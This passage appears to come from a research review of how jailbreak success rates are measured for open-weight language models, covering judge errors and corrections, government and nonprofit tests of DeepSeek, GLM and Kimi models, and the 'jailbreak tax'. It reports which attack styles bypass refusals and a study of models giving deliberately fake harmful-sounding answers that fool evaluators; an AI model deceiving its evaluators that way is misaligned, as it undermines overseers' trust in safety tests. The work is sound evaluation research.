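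In Galisai and colleagues' test of literary rewriting, the judges' bias towards "unsafe" probably inflated the measured rise. The formula can show how much this might matter. Suppose the judges caught 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless answers to rewritten requests. The measured rate of 55% would then correspond to a true rate of about 42%. The direct rate was under 4%, so the rise would still be about 38 points. To produce the whole rise by mistake, the judges would have had to flag about 54% of harmless answers, about as bad as phrase matching.

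Researchers can check for this problem by having people label a sample of answers from each condition. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did so with 250 answers to jailbreaks that use images. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have raised the ASR by an estimated 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another. The main rankings stayed the same, but the gap between those two conditions changed by more than ten points.

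### How accurate are judges on difficult answers?

The most pessimistic results come from Schwinn and colleagues, who collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B. The answers came from direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak. They then tested four trained judges on 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that, though the paper gives their accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

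The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. For direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% accurate on those of the larger Gemma. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. Combining the judges didn't either, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong. A majority vote, which many studies use, can therefore be wrong.

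However, these figures cover only answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already marked harmful, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only those to save effort. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the figures don't show how accurate the judges are on answers in general. Suppose a judge labels 900 plain refusals correctly but gets only 57 of 100 other answers right. Its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 95.7%. The removal of refusals probably helps explain why HarmBench's classifier did so much worse here than in Mu's test.

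The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many of the labelled answers were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is only about 22% of the total. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also says that the lowest harm scores were the most common. If the counts are right, more than three-quarters of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

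Difficult answers matter most when an attacker gets many tries and one flagged answer counts as success. Given 50 harmless answers, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of such answers would flag at least one about 40% of the time, if its errors were independent. One attack tested by Schwinn and colleagues made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Only one of their attacks, in which a language model rewrote the requests, closely resembles indirect prompting, so the results may not carry over to stories or scholarly rewrites.

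### Small models as judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier and three small prompted models on 596 answers, each labeled by three people. Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the answers (45%) were harmful. The table shows each judge's precision, its recall, and the ASR it would have produced on these answers, all in percent.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
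|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0 | 64.8 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 17.4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

The classifier found nearly all the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. The prompted models were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. The results from the two Qwen judges alone would make the tested models look quite safe.

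All the answers in Gao's study came from a set that HarmBench's creators built to check their own classifier, so the test may favour that classifier. Gao didn't try to improve the instructions for the prompted models, and better wording might have raised their recall. All three prompted models had fewer than eight billion parameters, and Gao tested no leading closed model. The results are a reason for caution about small, untuned judges, but they don't show that trained classifiers are always better than prompted models.

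Bin Safi's larger study supports that warning. Llama-3.1-8B marked none of 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B as harmful, yet it agreed with a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. This agreement means little, because Gemini classed 71.6% of the answers as refusals. Even without the three small judges, the highest ASR from any remaining judge was 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest for each set of answers.

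Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the open-weight gpt-oss-20b counted slightly more answers as harmful than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Bin Safi asked the judges to choose among four categories, and the small models labelled most of the harmful answers "evasive". They might do better with a simple choice between harmful and harmless, which the study didn't test. The human labels, from small samples, gave higher rates of harm than Gemini did, so even the stronger judge may have undercounted harmful answers.

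### Correcting for errors

Gao proposes multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, a correction that Schwinn and colleagues also use. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed, so the result equals the true ASR multiplied by the judge's recall.

On Gao's own data, the correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's ASR estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. But it makes Phi-3.5-mini's estimate worse, lowering it from 36% to 29%. The two Qwen estimates hardly change and remain far too low. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't fix low recall.

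Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. In the worked example, the same judge has a precision of 83% on indirect requests but only 27% on direct ones, because so few of the direct answers are harmful. Applying the indirect precision to both rates would give 10.9% for direct requests and 31.5% for indirect ones. The rise would be 20.6 points, further from the true 31 than the uncorrected 24.8. Using the right precision for each condition would give 27.9 points.

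Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older method that solves the error formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the worked example, this correction recovers the true rates exactly: (13.2 − 10) / 0.8 = 4% and (38 − 10) / 0.8 = 35%. It works even when harmful answers are more common in the test than in the human-labelled sample, if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

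Researchers have to estimate those error rates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they use 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers for the estimate and test 200 goals, as before. Lee and colleagues' method would then give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 13% for direct requests and about 25% to 45% for indirect ones. The rise would still be clear, but the ratio between the two rates would be almost meaningless.

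The correction can fail badly if the judge's error rates on the answers being scored differ from those on the sample used to check it. With the MLCommons judge's false positive rate of 29.7% and its measured ASR of 20.1% for direct requests, the formula gives a true rate of about −18%, which is impossible. The judge must have had a lower false positive rate on the direct answers than on the sample. If its rate was higher on the answers to jailbreaks than on the direct answers, some of the 20-point Resilience Gap could be judge error.

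*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can strengthen a false conclusion. On a set of biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a language-model judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points. Estimating error rates separately for each model brought the difference close to zero, but with a confidence interval from −64 to +53 points. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, so no formula could reliably correct its scores.

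### What a study should report

Bin Safi, Chouldechova and colleagues, Fiedler and Gao all recommend that researchers publish more about their judges. For a study of indirect prompting, the most useful details are:

- the exact judge, its full instructions and the number of times it scored each answer
- the number of answers it put in each category, which can reveal a judge that almost never chooses "harmful"
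- its TPR and FPR against human labels, with confidence intervals, for each model and separately for direct and indirect requests
- how the researchers chose the human-labelled sample, which should include answers that the judge marked safe, and how often the people agreed
- the uncorrected ASR alongside any corrected one, with the method of correction

These checks can show that a judge is too weak, or its errors too uneven, to support a comparison. Fiedler advises researchers to make a weaker claim then, and warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

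## Which model families resist better?

No family of open-weight models does best in every test. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually beat most of the others, and the large Mistral and DeepSeek models usually do badly, but the rankings of Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GLM vary from test to test. A developer's investment in safeguards seems to matter more than a model's size or general ability.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

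The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models answered 8%.

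The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Only gpt-oss is open-weight, so the comparison mixes differences between countries with differences between open and closed models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights. That can't be true of the three closed models, whose weights are not public. If CAISI reached them through an online service, as it did in later tests, the service's filters may have blocked some requests that the models would have answered.

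Still, filters and closed weights probably don't explain the whole gap. If the 8% is a plain average of the four American models, none of them can have answered more than 32% of the requests. One of the four is gpt-oss, which would then be at least 62 points below DeepSeek even though both have public weights.

CAISI had a political reason to make the comparison. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But an independent nonprofit, FAR.AI, later got similar results with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model on requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every direct request, but under three jailbreaks it answered between 98% and 100% of the requests in every domain. They used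 DeepSeek's own online service, so any filters on that service didn't prevent the failures.

### Conflicting results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's newer *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favourable to another Chinese developer. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI concluded that it was potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models in its tests, which included Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek V4 model. With only 30 requests, though, a single answer changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points.

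GLM-5.2 did less well in biology, where it answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and the Chinese models without added filters, as a user would run them at home. This is a realistic comparison of what users face, but it can't show which models have better refusal training.

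SaferAI, a nonprofit, reached a much harsher verdict. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

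A second CAISI test helps reconcile the two results. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten agentic tasks that required it to develop an exploit for a software flaw, and it never refused. The task descriptions covered technical work without including a malicious purpose, and SaferAI's tasks were probably similar. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to refuse cyber requests mainly when the user states a malicious purpose. That is a weakness against indirect prompting, which hides the purpose, even though the jailbreaks CAISI tried mostly failed.

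It's less clear that a model should refuse all exploit-development tasks, since security staff also develop exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous. SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 places few limits on this work but doesn't measure a rise in harmful output.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), where its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or an attack on a simulated company network. The two institutes had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so we can't use this test to compare refusals between countries.

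### Broader comparisons

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 companies. Each prompt was the last message of a scripted conversation in the MultiBreak collection, sent without the earlier messages. Their main judge looked for refusal phrases. By that measure, the open-weight GLM-5 had an ASR of 2.6% and Qwen3.5-9B 3.5%, compared with 12.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, an older closed model.

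These low rates are suspicious. The prompts included 254 harmless ones (9.7% of the total), so a model that answered all of those and no others would have scored 9.7%. GLM-5's rate works out at about 68 answers, so it must have failed to answer at least 73% of the harmless prompts. It may have refused far too much, or it may have run out of tokens. Helm and colleagues capped each output at 512 tokens and counted an empty answer as a refusal, so models that reason at length could have reached the cap before answering.

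Arena, a company that ranks models by users' blind votes, has tested open-weight models as agents. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), gives the first results, from December 3. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on 15 models with no internet access, and used other models to judge whether the tested models had helped.

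On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. Counting a request as successful if any of its five runs succeeded raised MiniMax's rate to 68.3%. If every request had been equally likely to work, five independent runs would have raised the rate to about 95%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain requests. Arena calls these results a preview and has not yet tested closed models. The results don't measure the effect of indirect prompting, because there are no matched direct and disguised versions of each request.

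### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. The index combines four evaluations adapted from public tests, including FORTRESS, with a fifth that Artificial Analysis developed to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out matters of judgment such as political bias.

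A model's score combines its refusal rate on harmful requests with its answer rate on harmless ones, and refusals count for more. If refusals counted for two-thirds of the score, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, the same as a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. Yet the second model would answer harmful requests two and a half times as often (25% versus 10%).

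The combined score suits a company choosing a model, since it penalises over-refusal, but it doesn't measure the rise in ASR. A model could score well by handling ordinary requests sensibly and still fail often under attack. The result of the fifth evaluation alone would be more informative about jailbreaks.

The index is more useful for comparing open-weight families with one another than with closed models, because only the closed models are tested with their makers' filters on. Its launch partners include companies that sell AI security products (Cisco, Gray Swan and HiddenLayer) and companies that release models, such as NVIDIA and Microsoft.

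### The results side by side

This table lists the main results for open-weight families. Figures are percentages of requests or runs that led to harmful output, unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Date | Test | Model versions and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | September 2025 | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528 94; four American models 8 |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | November 2025 | Multi-turn attacks | Gemma 3 1B 25.9; gpt-oss-20b 39.7; GLM-4.5-Air 48.4; Phi-4 54.2; DeepSeek v3.1 79.7; Qwen3-32B 86.2; Llama 3.3 70B 87.0; Mistral Large-2 92.8 |
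| Bisconti and colleagues | Late 2025 | Requests in verse | gpt-oss-120b 8.9; gpt-oss-20b 23.3; Llama 4 Maverick 43.4; Llama 4 Scout 49.6 |
| Galisai and colleagues | April 2026 | Literary and scholarly rewriting | Qwen 3.5 27B 29.3; gpt-oss-120b 55.6; gpt-oss-20b 59.5; Llama 4 Scout 61.5; Llama 4 Maverick 63.6; Gemma 4 31B 68.4; GLM-5.1 72.3; Kimi K2.5 74.1; DeepSeek V3.2 74.5; Mistral Large above 74.5 |
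| Struppek and colleagues | May 2026 | Three jailbreaks, high-risk requests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Malicious cyber requests with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | GLM-5.2 refused most |
| SaferAI, via The Next Web | 2026 | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | GLM-5.2 refused none |
| Mondal and colleagues | September 2026 | Persuasion in Indian languages | Llama-3.1-8B 69; Gemma3-4B 74; Qwen3-8B 78 |
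| Helm and colleagues | 2026 | Last messages of scripted conversations | GLM-5 2.6; Qwen3.5-9B 3.5 |
| Arena, via 凤凰网科技 | December 2026 | Dangerous requests to agents | Inkling 2 Small 3.6; Kimi K3.1 Pro 8.4; MiniMax M3.1 Flash 44.2 |

Models within a row are comparable, although the NIST row also reflects differences in access. Figures from different rows are not. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 8.4% and Kimi K2.5's 74.1% come from different requests, judges and kinds of task, so they don't show that Moonshot's models became nine times safer. The rows for verse and literary rewriting come closest to being comparable, because they are from the same research group.

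### Do the rankings agree?

Cisco's test using conversations and Galisai and colleagues' test using rewrites both covered seven open-weight families: DeepSeek, Gemma, GLM, gpt-oss, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The two rankings, from most to least resistant, have a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Qwen ranked fifth in Cisco's test and first in the other, while Gemma ranked first in Cisco's and fourth in the other. In both tests, gpt-oss ranked second and Mistral last.

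With only seven families, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with no agreement or with a fair amount. Only gpt-oss-20b was the same version in both tests, and the Gemma model had one billion parameters in the first and 31 billion in the second, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between releases. Gpt-oss's ranking is also uncertain, because Cisco's 2026 retest of gpt-oss-20b found about twice the earlier multi-turn rate.

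GLM's results are harder to attribute to new versions. GLM-5 looked extremely resistant to Helm and colleagues' prompts, GLM-5.1 gave harmful answers to nearly three-quarters of the literary rewrites, and GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious requests. Z.ai could have changed its safety training between releases, but the tests differ so much that a single model could have produced all three results.

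Rankings agree much better when the models and prompts stay the same and only the judge changes. Helm and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of the answers. The average ASR over 79 models was 22.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 51.3% with the phrase-matching judge, but the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.87. A study with a poor judge may therefore still rank models in roughly the right order, even if its rates are wrong.

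Models that score alike on standard tests can also differ on harder ones. The cloud company Ubicloud found that open-weight models matched the leading closed model in its comparison on benchmarks including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. It excluded prompts that a provider's filter had blocked, which removed one advantage that closed models have in other comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect record on direct requests shows that such results may be a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks.

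A new model's family is a poor predictor of how well it will resist jailbreaks. Helm and colleagues predicted each model's attack success rate (ASR) from the average ASR of other models by the same company. Their predictions were more accurate when they instead sent the model only five prompts and combined the results with stored answers from other models.

How a company deploys a model can matter as much as which model it picks. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, a wider spread than between the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the literary test. The phrase-matching judge probably inflates these rates, and some of the system prompts contained explicit safety guidelines, which most of the studies in the table don't use. To learn how often a product will fail, a buyer therefore has to test the exact version and instructions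 that customers will use.

### Size and general capability

The evidence on whether larger models resist better is mixed. The smaller gpt-oss model failed more often than the larger one on verse, on literary rewriting and in Cisco's 2026 retest. TELUS Digital, which sells AI services to businesses, found that small open models had substantially higher attack success rates than large flagship models, but flagship models also tend to come from companies with more money for safety work. Within the older Qwen and Llama-2 families, each made by a single developer, larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Gemma 3 1B ranked first in Cisco's test, but this may be more because it gave poor answers than because it refused firmly.

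General ability doesn't predict resistance well either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) used data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan to plot models' robustness against their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but a straight-line fit to GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

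Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a better one might show a stronger link. The correlation could also be stronger among models from a single company than it is across companies. Still, the weak correlation is consistent with the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable model that had almost no resistance to FAR.AI's jailbreaks. In a safety report on several leading models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether gains in ability have brought matching gains in safety.

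### Reasoning

TELUS Digital reports an average ASR of 19.9% for reasoning models and 55.1% for other models, with a gap in all 15 categories of vulnerability. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the comparison is between different models and reasoning models are generally newer. Cisco ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in Grok 4.1 Fast, and the model was much more resistant with reasoning on. But DeepSeek R1-0528 is also a reasoning model, and it answered 94% of CAISI's malicious requests.

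Arena also reports that agents complied with the dangerous request 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. Many of the written replies were probably already refusals, since an agent that is going to refuse doesn't need a tool. The difference therefore doesn't prove that making an agent write first would prevent harm. A refusal also doesn't always mean that no harm was done, because in 29.5% of cases the agent refused only after taking an action.

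### Safety effort and stated priorities

The best evidence that safety effort matters comes from comparisons within one model, where size and ability stay the same. Davies describes a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to the company's targeted work on biological misuse. In a comparison between two models, AISI needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which was released six months later.

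FAR.AI draws a similar conclusion from the four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which varied more than a hundredfold in the cost of jailbreaking them. It credits the stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. But many of these defences are filters around a model, so an open-weight developer can't get the same protection from refusal training alone.

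DeepSeek may be an example of an open-weight developer that puts little effort into safeguards. One of the three jailbreaks that worked on V4-Pro was written for the earlier V3.2 and had already been shared on social media. It worked on the new model without any changes. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to DeepSeek's safeguards had failed to fix a known weakness.

Published safety results are a rougher measure of effort. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

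A model can be relatively resistant even if its developer publishes no safety framework. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, yet CAISI found that model more resistant than its Chinese rivals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the next version's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. No test yet shows how much the extra time helped.

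Cisco advises companies choosing an open-weight model to find out whether its developer puts safety or capability first. That advice fits the large gaps between developers, but stated priorities are weak evidence on their own. Cisco gave Google as its example of a safety-minded developer, yet five months later Gemma 4 31B resisted literary rewriting less well than either gpt-oss model.

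## What does a high rate say about real danger?

A high attack success rate (ASR) shows that a model often complied with harmful requests. The danger depends on whether its answers are accurate and specific enough to use, and whether they let someone do something they couldn't do before. For example, a model asked for lock-picking instructions might describe a lock that doesn't exist, or it might give accurate instructions that are already in library books. Some judges would count both answers as successes.

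### Empty answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gave the first systematic evidence that many responses counted as successful jailbreaks had no useful content. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into a language with few speakers. The paper reporting that rate included a truncated example in which GPT-4 seemed to start explaining how to make a bomb. The full answers were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

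Their own test has 313 harmful requests, and a language model scores each answer with this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the answer's specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an enthusiastic reply with no information.

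Souly and colleagues compared several judges with people's ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a phrase-matching program scored answers 0.48 too high, and four language-model judges from earlier work scored them 0.15 to 0.35 too high. The StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges were within about 0.02 of people's ratings. Phrase matching also ranked jailbreak methods badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, so methods it rated higher tended to be ones that people rated lower. Phrase matching ranked models fairly well in Helm and colleagues' data, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that it can rank attacks.

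Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models more willing to help but less able to. To separate these effects, they used 37 methods to disguise harmful requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model without refusal training that would have answered the requests undisguised. They also tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless exam questions altered by the same methods. In both experiments, the methods that most often got past refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers. However, the researchers counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, which garbled answers don't contain, so a method that merely confused models would have looked effective. This may explain part of the link.

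A false answer can get a high StrongREJECT score if it is convincing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces a version of the judge's instructions that includes no direct question about whether the answer is true and requires the judge to choose the higher rating when unsure. Models often make things up, and *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations. It added separate checks for whether an answer was factually correct and whether it would work.

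### The jailbreak tax

Few people can check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and researchers have good reason not to try them out. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

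tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answered count towards its accuracy, so the tax doesn't depend on how often the jailbreak works. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 94% of the mathematics problems. The worst tax on these problems was 91%, which would leave it solving about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. Retraining the model to answer again also reduced accuracy only slightly, so the loss came from particular attacks and not from the refusal training.

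The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. These attacks are also the most similar to the indirect prompting in most of the studies above. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, but some details may still have been lost. Changing a single number in a mathematics problem changes the right answer, whereas a request for a threatening letter would still work after much looser rewriting, so the loss on such requests could be far smaller.

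Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them without any extra training. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. To check whether the strange wording alone caused the drop in accuracy, they compared the results with versions about unicorns and magic potions.

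Larger Llama models lost no less accuracy when jailbroken than smaller ones did, but a newer study of closed models found that more capable models lost less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's own models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, by 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 built to help with any request lost 40%, so a jailbroken model may still fail at long tasks even when it can answer single questions correctly.

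The two studies used different attacks, which may explain why they disagree about capability. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the newer study encoded text, which weaker models often failed to decode. None of the 28 used a language model to rewrite the request, the kind of attack that reduced accuracy most in the earlier study. The nine that didn't rely on codes are more relevant here. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues plot, every model more capable than Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10% of its accuracy under such attacks.

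No one seems to have repeated this experiment on current open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best of them in December 2026 matched closed models from about the start of September, months after Opus 4.6 came out. If jailbreaks reduce capability less in more capable models, these models should lose little too. The closest direct evidence is less clear, since CAISI found that jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers on cyberattacks less detailed. Retraining a model's weights to stop it from refusing can also make it appear to comply even with requests it can't carry out, as *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found with Llama and Qwen models.

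### Answers that only sound harmful

Some wrong answers seem deliberate. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly incorrect or would not work. More capable models produced more believable fake answers. The behaviour varied unpredictably, even between models in the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

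These answers fooled every judge the researchers tested that reads only the model's output, so a high ASR may include some fake answers. A simple detector that reads the model's internal activity identified them reliably. The researchers checked the detector by testing it on questions whose answers they could verify, and by changing the internal activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Outsiders can run such a detector on an open-weight model but normally not on a closed one, so in this respect an open-weight model's ASR should be easier to interpret.

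A model that gives fake instructions would be a poor safeguard, though it might frustrate some attackers. Nobody can yet predict which models will do this, and an attacker who tests the instructions may discover that they are fake. They could also harm an honest user whose question only looked dangerous.

### What does a clean result prove?

A low rate also needs careful reading. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much can be learned from a test that finds no harmful answers. The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the popular AdvBench set. As with repeated attempts at one goal, the chance of no harmful answers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate of harm. The table gives this chance for 520 prompts. The last column gives the number of prompts, all without harmful answers, needed to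 cut the odds that the model has the harm rate in that row, rather than half that rate, by a factor of ten.

| True rate of harm | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Testing would almost certainly catch a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time but miss one that does so once in 100,000 times.

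The formula for the last column compares an elevated rate of harm, p₁, with an acceptable rate, p₀. To cut the odds that the rate is elevated to a fraction τ of what they were, a test needs at least this many clean prompts:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

For the first row, p₁ is 0.01, p₀ is 0.005 and τ is 0.1. The numerator is ln 0.1, or −2.3026, and the denominator is ln(0.99 / 0.995), or −0.005038. Dividing gives just over 457, so the test needs 458 prompts. After 520 clean prompts, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should give the higher one a probability of about 7%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 times, the probability in the same comparison would fall only from 50% to 49.9%.

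A result of zero harmful answers in 520 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. Smaller samples are compatible with much higher rates. In Galisai and colleagues' test, the two Claude models gave no harmful answers on weapons, but each result is based on fewer than 50 answers and is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

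These calculations assume that prompts are independent, but many test prompts are near-copies of each other. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, which is too few for even the first row of the table.

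A clean result also applies only to requests like those tested. Testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro on direct requests alone, however many, would not have shown how easily jailbreaks worked on it.

Better attackers can make up for small samples. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of their earlier value. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to do the same for a harm that occurs one time in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. A high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test if the attack works on nearly every model.

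### Do the rates overstate the danger or understate it?

People who think the rates overstate the real danger can point to empty answers, fake answers and lost accuracy. They can also argue that a good answer may add nothing to what a search engine provides. Souly and colleagues chose requests for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would be safe. A model with a perfect score on their test may therefore save someone no more than an hour of work.

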